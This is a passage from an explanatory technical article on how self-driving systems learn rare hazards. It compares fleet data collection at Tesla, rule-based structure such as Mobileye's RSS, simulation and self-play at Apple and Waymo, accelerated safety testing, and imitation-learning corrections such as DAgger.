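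Another of their findings fits poorly with the idea that irrelevant factors drop out. When they merged the categories of an image dataset into broader ones, so that the network had fewer distinctions to make, the rate of improvement did not change, but it changed a lot when they switched datasets or added noise. A simple choice between going and waiting may therefore be no easier to learn than a more detailed one if the scenes are equally complicated.

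Sharma and Kaplan also suggest that the surface could be shaped like a pancake, so thin in some directions that only very large networks can resolve them. Rare hazards might correspond to these thin directions. If so, a developer could measure a low dimension on ordinary driving and see errors fall quickly at first, then more slowly once only the thin directions were left to learn.

Neither team worked with driving data, and Elluswamy gave no estimate of effective dimension in his talk about Tesla's system, so the five and ten in the table are only illustrations. The neighbor method needs little more than a trained network and a sample of its inputs, so a company with a driving model could try it.

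### Tesla's ten billion miles

Tesla is the main company betting on this view. Its customers' cars collect data wherever they go, and its network learns behavior from human drivers that is hard to write down as rules. Elluswamy gave the example of a puddle that a car can avoid only by crossing into the oncoming lane. It is hard to write a formula that weighs the splash against the risk of crossing, but human drivers who can see that the oncoming lane is empty just go around, and the network can learn from them.

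Wayve, which sells driving software to carmakers such as Nissan, took a similar approach. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, committed the company to end-to-end networks from its start in 2017, according to Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. Waymo has also tried the approach, but it told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet its safety standard at the scale of its operations (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026).

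In *Master Plan, Part Deux*, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk (2016), expected worldwide regulatory approval of self-driving to require about 6 billion miles of driving, when Tesla's fleet was adding just over 3 million a day. In January 2026, during an online discussion of whether NVIDIA could catch up with Tesla, Musk wrote that safe unsupervised driving needs roughly 10 billion miles of training data. "Reality has a super long tail of complexity," he added, as quoted in CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* calls the second figure a moved goalpost, although the first was a guess about what regulators would require, not about the data needed to train the software.

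Tesla's customers passed the 10-billion-mile mark in May 2026. Carscoops' *Musk Said 10 Billion Miles Would Crack ‘Safe Unsupervised’ FSD* reports a total of 10.03 billion miles with Full Self-Driving switched on, more than 3.7 billion of them in cities. The fleet was adding about 29 million miles a day, twice as many as in January. By October the total had passed 16.7 billion, according to Tesla safety report figures relayed by a Chinese car blogger, 奶茶全糖去冰 (2026), in *特斯拉的FSD完全自动驾驶技术目前发展到什么阶段了？* Customers still had to supervise their cars. Tesla's unsupervised robotaxis had covered only a little over 380,000 miles by July, Compton (2026) reports in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*.

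Musk's post gave no derivation for the 10 billion. CleanTechnica asks whether it includes miles driven with much worse software in earlier years, whether it covers places with snow, and whether it depends on the car's sensors. By a rough calculation, hazards as rare as US road deaths, which Musk's 2016 plan put at one per 89 million miles, would arise about 112 times in total over ten billion miles. That gives the network about eleven examples of each kind if there are ten kinds, but if there are a thousand, it never sees most of them. The mileage needed therefore depends on how many kinds there are and how much a network can learn about one kind from another, neither of which can be determined from mileage alone.

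The public counter is also a poor measure of training data. Elluswamy mentioned 500 years of driving in his talk, and Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports, citing his post on X, that the fleet generates this much every day. At an average of 30 mph, that would be about 130 million miles a day, several times what customers were driving with Full Self-Driving on. Most of the raw material must therefore come from people driving their cars themselves. At that rate the fleet covers ten billion miles every eleven weeks. Elluswamy said the fleet produces more data than Tesla could ever store, and the network trains on a small selection of it.

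A high total does not guarantee competence in familiar places either. In August, *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) relayed a driver's report that a Tesla with a recent version of the software had failed to stop at an active railroad crossing and nearly driven into a train. One report is little evidence of how often this happens. But railroad crossings are common, and the fleet must have driven over a great many.

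### How a fleet finds rare events

Elluswamy listed several ways to pick out useful recordings: explicit triggers, small networks that detect particular scenes, and constant comparison of the model's predictions with what happened. A Tesla patent, *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), describes how the small networks could work, and gives tunnel exits as an example of something a driving network has trouble recognizing.

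1. Engineers gather a limited set of images, perhaps a hundred or a thousand, some with a tunnel exit and some without.
2. They run these images through the network that the cars already use, and take the numbers that come out of one of its layers, such as the second to last. They train a small classifier on those numbers.
3. Tesla sends the classifier to the fleet by wireless update, without changing the driving software.
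4. While a car drives, the classifier reads the output of the same layer and scores how likely the view is to contain a tunnel exit. The car uploads the recording only if the score is high enough and other conditions hold. Engineers might allow one recording every 30 minutes, or ask only for moments soon after an automated driving feature disengaged.
5. People label the uploaded images, and engineers train a new version of the driving network with them.

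The classifier needs little computing power because the driving network has already done most of the image processing. According to the patent, a fleet could start gathering pictures of cobblestone roads within minutes. The patent application was first filed in 2018, so Tesla's current system may differ. Engineers must also think of tunnel exits, and have some pictures of them, before they can use the method to find more.

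Comparing the software's plan with the driver's action can reveal situations that no engineer has thought of. While a person drives, the software can plan a path without carrying it out. In the notation of imitation learning, if the driver's response is y and the software's plan is π(o), the car would keep the recording when the mismatch L(y, π(o)) is large. For example, if the driver swerves around a ladder and the software planned to drive straight on, the car would keep the recording even though nobody wrote a ladder detector. Some mismatches are irrelevant, as when the driver pulls off to buy gas, and the method misses hazards that both the driver and the software overlook.

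Elluswamy showed a clip of one result that he credits to this kind of data. A car ahead of a Tesla began to spin on a highway. The Tesla was braking fairly hard, at about 4 meters per second squared, before the other car hit the barrier and bounced back toward the Tesla's lane. Tesla chose the clip, so it shows that the system can do this but not how reliably. Tesla also uses the same selection methods to build balanced test sets of scenes, since a random sample would be mostly uneventful highway driving.

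Selection can greatly change the proportions of the data. Suppose one situation in a million contains a certain hazard, and a filter keeps 90 percent of those situations and one in a thousand of the rest. The fleet's 1.6 trillion situations shrink to about 1.6 billion, of which 1.4 million contain the hazard. The hazard's share of the data rises from one in a million to one in about 1,100.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, object in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* that most driving situations have several right answers, while a recording contains only one. At the same intersection, one driver takes a gap in traffic and another waits for the next. Even if a policy has already learned that both are acceptable, training on each recording shifts it toward whatever that driver did. These random shifts interfere with what it is learning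 about rare cases.

Over T training steps, a case with probability p contributes a consistent push of about pT. The random pushes partly cancel and add up to about √(T/m) in the direction that matters for the rare case, where m is the dimension of the raw input. The consistent push outweighs them only when T reaches about

1/(m p²).

A case that is ten times rarer needs a hundred times as many steps. Liu and Feng's setting led to the same squared relationship, but here the noise persists even after the policy has learned ordinary driving. High dimension usually makes the problem harder, but here it helps because it spreads the noise over more directions.

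The effect on the overall error depends on how the rare cases are distributed. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume a Zipf distribution, in which the r-th most common case has probability proportional to r^(−β). With β = 2, the error falls as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much training. With β = 1.25, which gives a heavier tail, the error falls as T^(−1/10), and halving it takes 1,024 times as much. They derived these rates for a simple artificial network in which nine out of ten examples are of one common type, whose answer is one of two options chosen at random with equal odds. They conjecture that deeper networks would do even worse.

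The calculation assumes that examples arrive in their natural proportions, which fleet selection is designed to change. In the filtered data above, p is about 900 times as high, which cuts the required number of steps by a factor of roughly 800,000. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua criticize the "naive" strategy of just collecting more data, but they accept that end-to-end learning could work with a smarter approach to data. However, a filter can only concentrate hazards that some car in the fleet has encountered, and if the fleet has encountered a hazard once, even a perfect filter provides only one example.

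### Knowledge from outside driving

A hazard that rarely appears in driving recordings may be common in photographs, news reports and safety manuals. Vision-language models learn from large collections of images and text, and developers can train them further on driving, so not all the examples have to come from cars.

A policy trained only on ordinary traffic is likely to drive past the burning vehicle if the lanes around it are clear, because clear lanes in its recordings were nearly always safe. Waymo therefore adds a vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini and then fine-tuned on Waymo's own driving data. Gemini's training covered what fire is and why people keep away from it. The model can send a signal that prompts the car to take another route or turn around. A separate, faster network combines camera, lidar and radar data. The model and the network both feed a decoder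 that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectory.

Waymo gives a second example, in which a police officer directs traffic by hand at a collision. The gestures make sense only in context. Waymo says its vision-language models provide hints in situations far outside the standard training data. It also says these models respond too slowly to control a moving car and cannot locate objects well enough without other components. Elluswamy described a similar trade-off at Tesla, whose network can reason in words before it acts but would take too long if it did so for every decision.

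At 30 mph, a car covers about 13 meters every second. A fire visible from 200 meters away leaves about fifteen seconds to decide what to do, while a child who runs out between parked cars may leave one second. General knowledge can therefore best replace driving data when the task is to interpret an unusual scene and there is time to do it. It is much less useful for judging whether a gap in oncoming traffic is long enough or where a spinning car will end up, because those judgments depend on distances and speeds.

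It is still unclear how much driving data a pretrained model can replace. Waymo's two accounts describe what the model contributes but give no figures comparing performance on rare scenes with and without it. A fair comparison would need scenes that are rare both on the road and in the pretraining data. Burning cars are common in photographs, so success with them would not show that the model can handle a hazard that people seldom photograph or write about.

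## The case for built-in structure and simulated driving

Engineers can reduce what a driving policy has to learn from recordings. They can divide driving into parts that each need fewer examples, and write down rules, such as a minimum following distance, that the policy would otherwise have to infer. They can also simulate situations that the recordings lack. Researchers at Mobileye have made a mathematical case for built-in structure, and a team at Apple has trained a driving policy entirely in simulation. Waymo combines structure with simulation.

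### Fewer examples through intermediate concepts

In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) compare end-to-end training with what they call semantic abstraction, in which engineers build a system from modules with a clear meaning. In their highway example, one module detects vehicles in camera images, another detects them by radar, a third finds the lanes, and others make decisions such as following the car in front.

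Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua begin with validation, the checking of a finished system. Suppose the system is allowed to fail in at most a fraction ε of situations. If it actually fails twice that often, a tester will see one failure every 1/(2ε) situations on average. With far fewer examples than that, the tester cannot distinguish this system from an acceptable one, so the number of examples must grow in proportion to 1/ε. A limit of one failure in a billion situations requires on the order of a billion examples. They expect training to need several orders of magnitude more.

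Modules change the calculation when a failure requires several things to go wrong together. Suppose the car hits another vehicle only if its camera misses the vehicle (event z₁), its radar misses it too (z₂) and the vehicle is in a dangerous position (z₃). Suppose also that the earlier events make each later one at most c times as likely as it is overall. Then

P(failure) ≤ c³ P(z₁) P(z₂) P(z₃).

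In the paper's example, each probability is about one in a million and c is 1.1, so the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

Bounding the three probabilities separately takes far fewer examples than bounding their product directly. If an event never occurs in m random examples, its probability is at most 4 ln(1/δ)/m, with confidence 1 − δ. For three events and an overall confidence of 95 percent, 16,400 examples with none of the events limit each probability to one in a thousand. With c = 1.1, the chance of a failure is then at most 1.3 in a billion. A tester who counted only failures of the whole system would need about nine billion failure-free examples to reach the same bound. The reduction in examples grows exponentially with the number of events that must coincide, because each additional event multiplies the bound by roughly a thousandth.

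The saving disappears if c is large. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that c should be small, because a vehicle in a dangerous position is close and so easy to detect, and because unusual vehicles are more often at the side of the road than directly ahead. Using different kinds of sensors also helps, because radar works through heavy rain and fog that can blind a camera. But in the fatal crash that NIST analyzes, the white truck was in the car's path and hard to see. If radar missed one in ten of the vehicles that the camera missed, instead of about one in a thousand, the bound would be nearly a hundred times higher.

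Measuring c takes as much data as the modules were supposed to save. In the example, camera and radar both miss the same vehicle about once in a million examples, so a tester needs about a billion examples to collect a thousand such misses and see how many of those vehicles were in a dangerous position. The argument therefore holds only to the extent that engineers know from physics or geometry that the failures are nearly independent.

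The bound for the complete system also includes a term for failures that happen while every module works correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a tire explosion and assume such events are very rare. But the burning vehicle from the previous section also belongs in this term, because every module could correctly report clear lanes around it. Dividing the system into modules does not reduce the data needed to bound this term, so the argument is much stronger for dangers engineers have already thought of.

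More recent theory gives a different estimate of the saving for systems that apply the same learned rule T times in a row, as a language model does when it reasons step by step. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that when training examples show every intermediate step, the number of examples needed does not depend on T. When they show only the final answer, the number grows at most in proportion to T, rather than exponentially. Computation may be the bigger obstacle. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) cites a result that learning from final answers alone can be computationally hard even where learning each step is efficient.

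Learning intermediate concepts can also waste data. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs tasks in which the final answer is the same whichever intermediate rule is true, so learning the answer takes no examples, while learning the rule can take arbitrarily many. Similarly, a car would waste data if it had to learn the make of every parked vehicle before driving past.

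### A rule for keeping a safe distance

Mobileye has also applied structure to driving decisions. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, aim for one fatality per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate they give for human drivers. They calculate that demonstrating this on the road would take 30 billion miles of driving, which engineers would have to repeat after any change to the planning software.

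Their alternative is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules that a planner must obey however it makes its decisions. RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not take the right of way when others have not given it, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. RSS guarantees that the car will not cause a crash, as long as other road users behave within stated limits. It cannot rule out crashes altogether, because a car surrounded by others cannot stop them from driving into it.

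For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates by at most a while it is still responding and then brakes by at least b, and that the front car brakes by at most B. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car may need to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

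Suppose both cars are traveling at 20 meters per second (45 mph), with a response time of half a second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 meters per second squared. Then

d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 meters,

which is a gap of about two seconds.

When the gap becomes shorter than this, the rear car has time ρ to respond, and must then brake at a rate of at least b until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Because the front car may brake harder, the gap can keep shrinking until both cars are stationary, but the formula ensures that some gap remains. The same reasoning applies every time the gap becomes too short, so by induction the rear car never hits the front one. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms this for movement along the lane with a computer-checked proof, and uses the proof to derive software monitors that compare a simulated car's behavior with the rule.

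RSS greatly reduces the number of dimensions that matter. The rule for following another vehicle needs only the two vehicles' speeds and the distance between them. The car can also consider its neighbors one at a time, calculate a limit on its acceleration for each, and stay within the lowest limit. Ten road users therefore require ten short calculations, whereas a grid over their forty quantities had 10⁴⁰ cells.

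The guarantee depends on the numbers in the formula. If the front car brakes at 10 meters per second squared instead of 8, it stops in 20 meters instead of 25. In the worst case, the rear car then hits it at about 14 mph. Engineers could allow for this by assuming a higher B, but at the extreme they would have to treat every car ahead as if it could stop instantly. The safe distance would then be 65 meters, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would not allow a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the values, with different ones for wet or icy roads.

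Liu and Feng object that formal methods rest on assumptions that are hard to verify for all rare events. For example, a car may brake unusually hard or reverse toward the car behind it. The formula also needs correct measurements, and it offers no protection from a vehicle the sensors miss. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues address this with redundant sensing systems, which they estimate engineers could validate with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. The estimate assumes that the systems fail independently.

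Rules can improve training as well as catch errors on the road. In *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, researchers had simple rules take over whenever a network in training made an unsafe decision. A small network trained this way drove without collisions in simulated tests, while the same network trained without the rules crashed in every test. A larger network trained with the rules kept a somewhat longer minimum gap than one trained without them (1.69 seconds instead of 1.53), even after the researchers switched the rules off.

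### Waymo's learned features and explicit objects

Advocates of end-to-end training object that hand-built interfaces lose information, such as the cyclist's glance over the shoulder that Waymo's forecasting format leaves out. With unlimited data, a planner that receives all the sensor data can do at least as well as one that receives a summary. A summary can help only because training data is limited, and the benefit shrinks as that data grows.

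The design Waymo described in December 2025 passes on both kinds of information. Its main model sends to the planner embeddings, lists of numbers whose meaning is learned in training rather than defined by engineers. During training, corrections travel backward through the entire model, so a badly planned path can change what the perception part extracts from the sensors. If a cyclist's glance helps to predict a swerve, the model can learn to preserve it even if no one has defined a category for glances.

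Alongside the embeddings, the model produces explicit objects, their attributes and road map elements. Waymo uses these to check planned trajectories in the car, run simulations efficiently and score the system's driving.

In an August 2026 post, Waymo accepts much of the criticism of hand-built modules. The company began with separate models for tasks such as detecting pedestrians and reading traffic lights, and now calls this approach unmaintainable at scale. It has moved to fewer, larger models so that the data determines what is relevant "rather than brittle human priors".

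Waymo checks the planner's output with a separate onboard layer, which compares every proposed trajectory with physical limits and traffic laws and blocks any that breaks a limit or risks a collision. In an interview with Axios, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argued that even the best AI models hallucinate and that a car on the road can't go back and try again. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument because, as Axios points out, the safety standards it wants the industry to adopt favor a company with years of testing.

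The checking layer is AI-based, so it does not offer the kind of proof that RSS does. Its value depends on how often it fails when the planner has also failed, the same question of independence as with camera and radar. According to Waymo's 2025 post, the model that generates the trajectories also supplies signals for validating them, so a pedestrian it misses could be missing from both the plan and the check. Neither post gives a figure for how often the layer blocks a trajectory or lets a bad one through.

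### Learning to drive in simulated traffic

A policy can also learn from its own mistakes in closed-loop simulation, where a mistake costs only computing time. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a policy at Apple this way without any recordings of human driving. In self-play, copies of the policy control the other road users too, so the traffic becomes more skilled as the policy improves. Their simulator, Gigaflow, repeats the following steps:

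1. It places up to 150 road users at random positions on a map and gives each one a destination.
2. Each road user receives an observation containing its own motion, nearby road edges and traffic lights, and the positions and speeds of its nearest neighbors. The observation does not include the neighbors' destinations.
3. The policy chooses one of 12 actions for each road user, which are combinations of changes in forward and sideways acceleration.
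4. The simulator moves everyone forward by 0.3 seconds and checks whether anyone has collided or left the road.
5. Each road user receives a numerical reward. Reaching a waypoint raises it, while collisions, red-light violations and rough driving lower it.
6. The training software makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and actions that turned out worse less likely.

For the last step, a second network V estimates how much reward will follow from any given situation. In its simplest form, the *advantage* of an action is

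A = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where s is the situation before the action, s′ the situation after it, r the immediate reward and γ a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count less. If a car turns left too early and gets hit, A is strongly negative, so the policy becomes less likely to turn at such a moment. It can learn this without any recording of a left-turn crash.

Rare events are a problem in simulation too. As the policy improves, most of its experience is uneventful driving, where the second network's estimates are accurate and the advantage A is close to zero. The Apple team therefore discarded examples whose advantage was less than about 1 percent of the largest recent values. This removed about 80 percent of the data and more than doubled training speed.

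The team also varied the traffic. Each road user had its own size, from about a pedestrian's to a large vehicle's, and its own reward weights, so some were cautious and others tended to run red lights. Up to 5 percent occasionally could not see other vehicles, and up to 10 percent braked sharply for no reason.

In a full training run, the simulated road users covered 1.6 billion kilometers (a billion miles), or about 9,500 years of driving. The run took less than ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. At the team's estimate of under $5 per million kilometers, the driving cost less than $8,000. The team used only eight base maps, with 136 kilometers of road in total, and stretched and mirrored them to produce 128 variants. Many skills took a very long time to appear. In one test with closed roads, the policy at first managed only right turns. It took the full 1.6 billion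 kilometers before all cars reliably completed unprotected left turns and U-turns.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested this one policy, without further training, on three benchmarks:

- **CARLA** uses artificial towns with scripted hazards.
- **nuPlan** uses scenes reconstructed from real driving in four cities.
- **Waymax** uses scenes from Waymo's recordings.

The policy beat the best previous systems on all three benchmarks, including systems designed for just one of them. In Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the team judged only five of them to be avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, a simulated car swerved into the policy's car or the scenario began with a collision already under way.

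These tests used recorded places and starting positions, but mostly did not involve encounters with people. In both nuPlan and Waymax, a simple formula for following the car ahead controlled the other vehicles' speed. The team's average of 17.5 years and more than 3 million kilometers of driving between incidents comes from simulations in which the same policy controlled all the traffic and the settings put safety first. That figure is not comparable to the US average the team gives for reference, about 829,000 kilometers per police-reported crash, because US drivers share the road with drunk and distracted people.

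### What the simulator leaves out

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes an attempt to build a similar system for Tartu, Estonia, and shows how much depends on details of the simulator. The team trained two policies on a detailed map of the city. On three sets of CARLA routes, their transformer scored 29, 17 and 23 out of 100, while the Apple policy scored 93, 99 and 92. Their networks were about a tenth the size of Apple's and had much less simulated experience (57 years for the transformer), but they also traced many failures to specific design choices.

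The transformer ran many red lights, for example. Sisask and colleagues examined 110 violations and attributed about 84 percent to a difference in rules, because CARLA penalizes a car that has crossed the stop line but not fully entered the intersection when the light turns red. In the rest, the policy had learned to get around the red light by driving through the oncoming lane, because the simulator represented the light as a line across only the lane entering the intersection.

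The simulated cars also hit light poles in CARLA, because the team had left poles out of the observations, and did not learn to stop for stop signs, because the simulator gave no reward for it. They learned to avoid each other without learning who has priority. In 63 scenarios where a car on a side road met one on the main road, there were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way 59 percent of the time. Hiding the stop lines changed who yielded in only one scenario.

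Two copies of a self-play policy can agree on any convention that works, including one that would baffle a person. That is a problem on roads with human drivers, who expect others to follow the same conventions they do. *SPACeR* (2025) calls this divergence from human behavior one of the main challenges for using self-play policies in the real world.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tried to correct this with a small amount of recorded driving. They first trained a policy τ by imitation on a short sample of human driving, and then trained the main policy π by self-play with an added penalty:

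total loss = self-play loss + λ × (average divergence of π from τ).

The divergence measures how far π's action probabilities are from those of the imitator, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The average is over situations that π gets into by its own driving, which helps against covariate shift. To test the result, the researchers put each policy into 10,000 recorded scenes in which the other road users repeated what they had done in reality:

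| Training method | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with penalty | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with penalty | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 30 hours | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

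Adding half an hour of recorded human driving to self-play cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data made no clear difference. However, the policy left the road about twice as often as it did with self-play alone. The method also used more recorded data than that half hour, because the maps, starting positions and destinations for self-play came from Waymo's dataset. The replayed drivers could not react, so the test does not measure how well the policy would interact with people.

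All of these policies received exact positions of other road users instead of camera images. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that sensing would have to be modeled much more closely before such a policy could drive a real car. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) moves in this direction by using simulated camera images and self-play DAgger, a form of distillation from a teacher model. With this method, a network needed about 3,000 times fewer steps to pass a score of 60 in the simulator than with reinforcement learning directly from images. The researchers then adapted their driving models to real camera images, using pairs of simulated and real views of the same scene. They report a 60 percent relative gain on a closed-loop benchmark, though so far this result also comes from simulation.

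### Testing on the dangerous moments

Simulation can also shorten safety testing, which takes so long on the road because crashes are rare. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated background cars to create dangerous situations for a self-driving car. Following the idea behind the curse of rarity theorem, they used only training data from critical states, in which a crash is possible within a short time, such as one second. The software removes all other states and links the remaining ones, so the reward at the end of a drive goes directly to the moments that could have affected the outcome.

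In one experiment, eight background cars were trained to make a self-driving car crash more often. They learned to do this with dense reinforcement learning, which discarded 80.5 percent of the simulated drives entirely and 99.3 percent of all time steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress.

Aggressive traffic produces more crashes than real traffic, so Feng and colleagues correct for it with a technique called importance sampling. Let P(x) be the probability of a sequence of maneuvers x in normal traffic and q(x) its probability in the test. Each crash then counts as

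P(x) / q(x)

of a crash. For example, if the test makes a dangerous cut-in a thousand times more likely than normal, a crash that results from it counts as a thousandth. In a simulated two-lane highway test, about 3 in 1,000 drives ended in a crash, compared with 1.6 in 10 million in normal traffic. On average, each test crash therefore counted as about a twenty-thousandth of a crash.

The table shows how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within about 30 percent:

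| Test | Normal traffic | Trained background cars | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m drives | 190 million | 91,000 | About 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km drives | 1.7 million | 1,800 | About 940 times |
| Urban roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | About 2,400 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | About 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | About 180,000 times |

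In the last two rows, a real Lincoln sedan with open-source driving software drove on an empty track while responding to virtual cars.

The weighting makes the estimate correct on average for the traffic model that supplies P(x), but it cannot correct errors in that model. Feng and colleagues built their model from recordings of real drivers, but it covers only road geometry and moving objects, two of the six layers of driving conditions described earlier. It contains no weather, so tests based on it cannot show that a car brakes too late on wet asphalt. They say engineers could add the other layers by collecting more data, but that would bring back part of the original problem. They also used the method only for testing and left training safer driving policies for later work.

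### Waymo's Simulator and Critic

Waymo uses simulation for both training and testing. The simulator starts from the explicit objects and road maps in Waymo's main model and generates matching camera and lidar data. Engineers can change the weather or the time of day with a text prompt, and control the other road users and traffic lights separately. For example, they can turn a recording of an afternoon at an intersection into a rainy night with a car that runs the red light.

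Simulated driving on this scale produces far more situations than people could review, so Waymo built an automated evaluator, the Critic. It looks for illegal and dangerous driving as well as minor faults such as uncomfortable braking. According to the August post, it examines millions of miles of road driving each week, and tens of billions of miles in simulation. Waymo uses it in two cycles. In the inner cycle, the driving policy practices in the simulator and the Critic's judgments serve as rewards. The outer cycle starts on the road:

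1. The Critic flags poor driving by Waymo's driverless cars.
2. Waymo generates better alternatives for those situations and trains the policy on them.
3. The simulator tests the new policy, and the Critic verifies that the fault is gone.
4. Waymo releases the new version once it has passed the company's safety review.

The outer cycle partly answers the objection that a simulator contains only what its makers put in, because new situations from the road keep entering the simulator. But this depends on the Critic detecting that something went wrong. Waymo says that without a good Critic the driver might be "grading its own homework", yet the driver, simulator and Critic all derive from the same underlying model. Waymo presents this as a strength because improving the model benefits all three, but all three could also share its blind spots. If the model does not represent black ice, for example,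 the driver will not slow down for it, the simulator will not produce it, and the Critic may not flag the speed as a mistake.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, who favor built-in structure, are skeptical of simulation as proof of safety. They argue that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving policy. Suppose a simulator predicts one policy's accident rate almost perfectly. Engineers then switch to a new policy that, once in a hundred million cases, does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator may not model that confusion, because the old policy never caused it, and the simulator's accuracy on the old policy would not reveal the gap.

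This objection applies most strongly to claims about very low accident rates. A simulator can be useful for training without predicting those rates, and any failure that occurs in simulation is worth investigating, even though some will turn out to be simulator errors. Waymo maintains that a system matures only through driverless miles, and does not treat simulation as sufficient either.

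## The case for human correction by taking over the wheel

A simulator lets a policy learn from its own mistakes, but only those the simulator can reproduce. On the road, a person in the driver's seat can correct a mistake as the car makes it. Recordings of human driving contain few such corrections. A policy that stops halfway through a left turn needs an example of how to recover, but most human drivers never stop there.

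### How small errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how much damage covariate shift can do. Suppose a policy π makes T decisions in a row, and each decision costs between 0 (harmless) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let e be the probability that the policy chooses differently from a human expert, averaged over the states that the expert reaches in T steps. If J(π) is the policy's expected total cost and J(π*) is the expert's, then

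J(π) ≤ J(π*) + eT².

Until the policy makes its first mistake, it is in the same states as the expert, so its chance of making that mistake at step t is at most eₜ, its error rate on the expert's states at that step. After the mistake, it may be in a state that no recording contains. In the worst case, every remaining decision is then as bad as possible, for a total cost of at most T. The error rates eₜ add up to eT over the whole drive, so the expected extra cost is at most eT × T.

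A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 1,000 in 100 seconds. If e = 0.0001, the chance of any mistake in that time is at most one in ten, but the bound on the extra cost is

0.0001 × 1,000² = 100.

The cost reaches 100 if all the mistakes come at the first step, because one drive in ten then goes wrong immediately and stays wrong for all 1,000 decisions. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, about half the drive remains on average when one occurs, so the cost is closer to 50. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence and uses each prediction as its next input. With the same e and T, the formula for that example gives about 47 mistakes.

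The bound is much lower if the policy has the error rate e on the states that it reaches by its own driving. Let u be the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + ueT.

To see why, imagine a series of drives. In the first, the expert makes every decision. In the second, the policy makes the first decision and the expert makes the rest, and in each later drive the policy takes over one more decision. Each handover adds at most u to the cost, and only if the policy chooses differently from the expert, which happens with average probability e. After T handovers, the policy makes every decision, and the extra cost is at most ueT. With u = 1, this bound is 0.1 instead of 100.

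The value of u depends on the mistake. If the car drifts toward the edge of its lane and an expert would need two seconds to bring it back, u is at most about 20 and the bound is 2. If the car turns into the path of an oncoming vehicle when no one could prevent the crash, u can be close to T, and the bound is back to about 100. Training on the policy's own states therefore helps most with mistakes that a good driver could still correct. The comparison assumes that the policy can reach the same error rate on its own states, which may be harder because they are more varied than the expert's.

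Dean Pomerleau, who developed the 1989 driving network ALVINN, used an early remedy. He shifted camera images sideways, so that the road looked as it would from a vehicle that had strayed, and paired each image with steering that led back to the middle. The right correction for that kind of error can be calculated from geometry, but a shifted image cannot show how an oncoming driver reacts when the car edges out too early.

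### Learning from the policy's own states

Ross and colleagues proposed a more general remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. An expert drives, and developers train a first policy to imitate the recordings.
2. The policy drives, and the software records the states it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action they would have taken.
4. Developers add the new examples to all the earlier ones and train the next policy on the whole collection.
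5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, and finally keep the policy that performs best in validation.

In step 2, the expert can make some of the decisions, with a share that shrinks each round. Otherwise, a poor early policy may fill the dataset with states that a better policy would never reach. If the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to T and some policy can fit the collected examples well, the theory guarantees that at least one of the resulting policies has a low error rate on the states it reaches itself.

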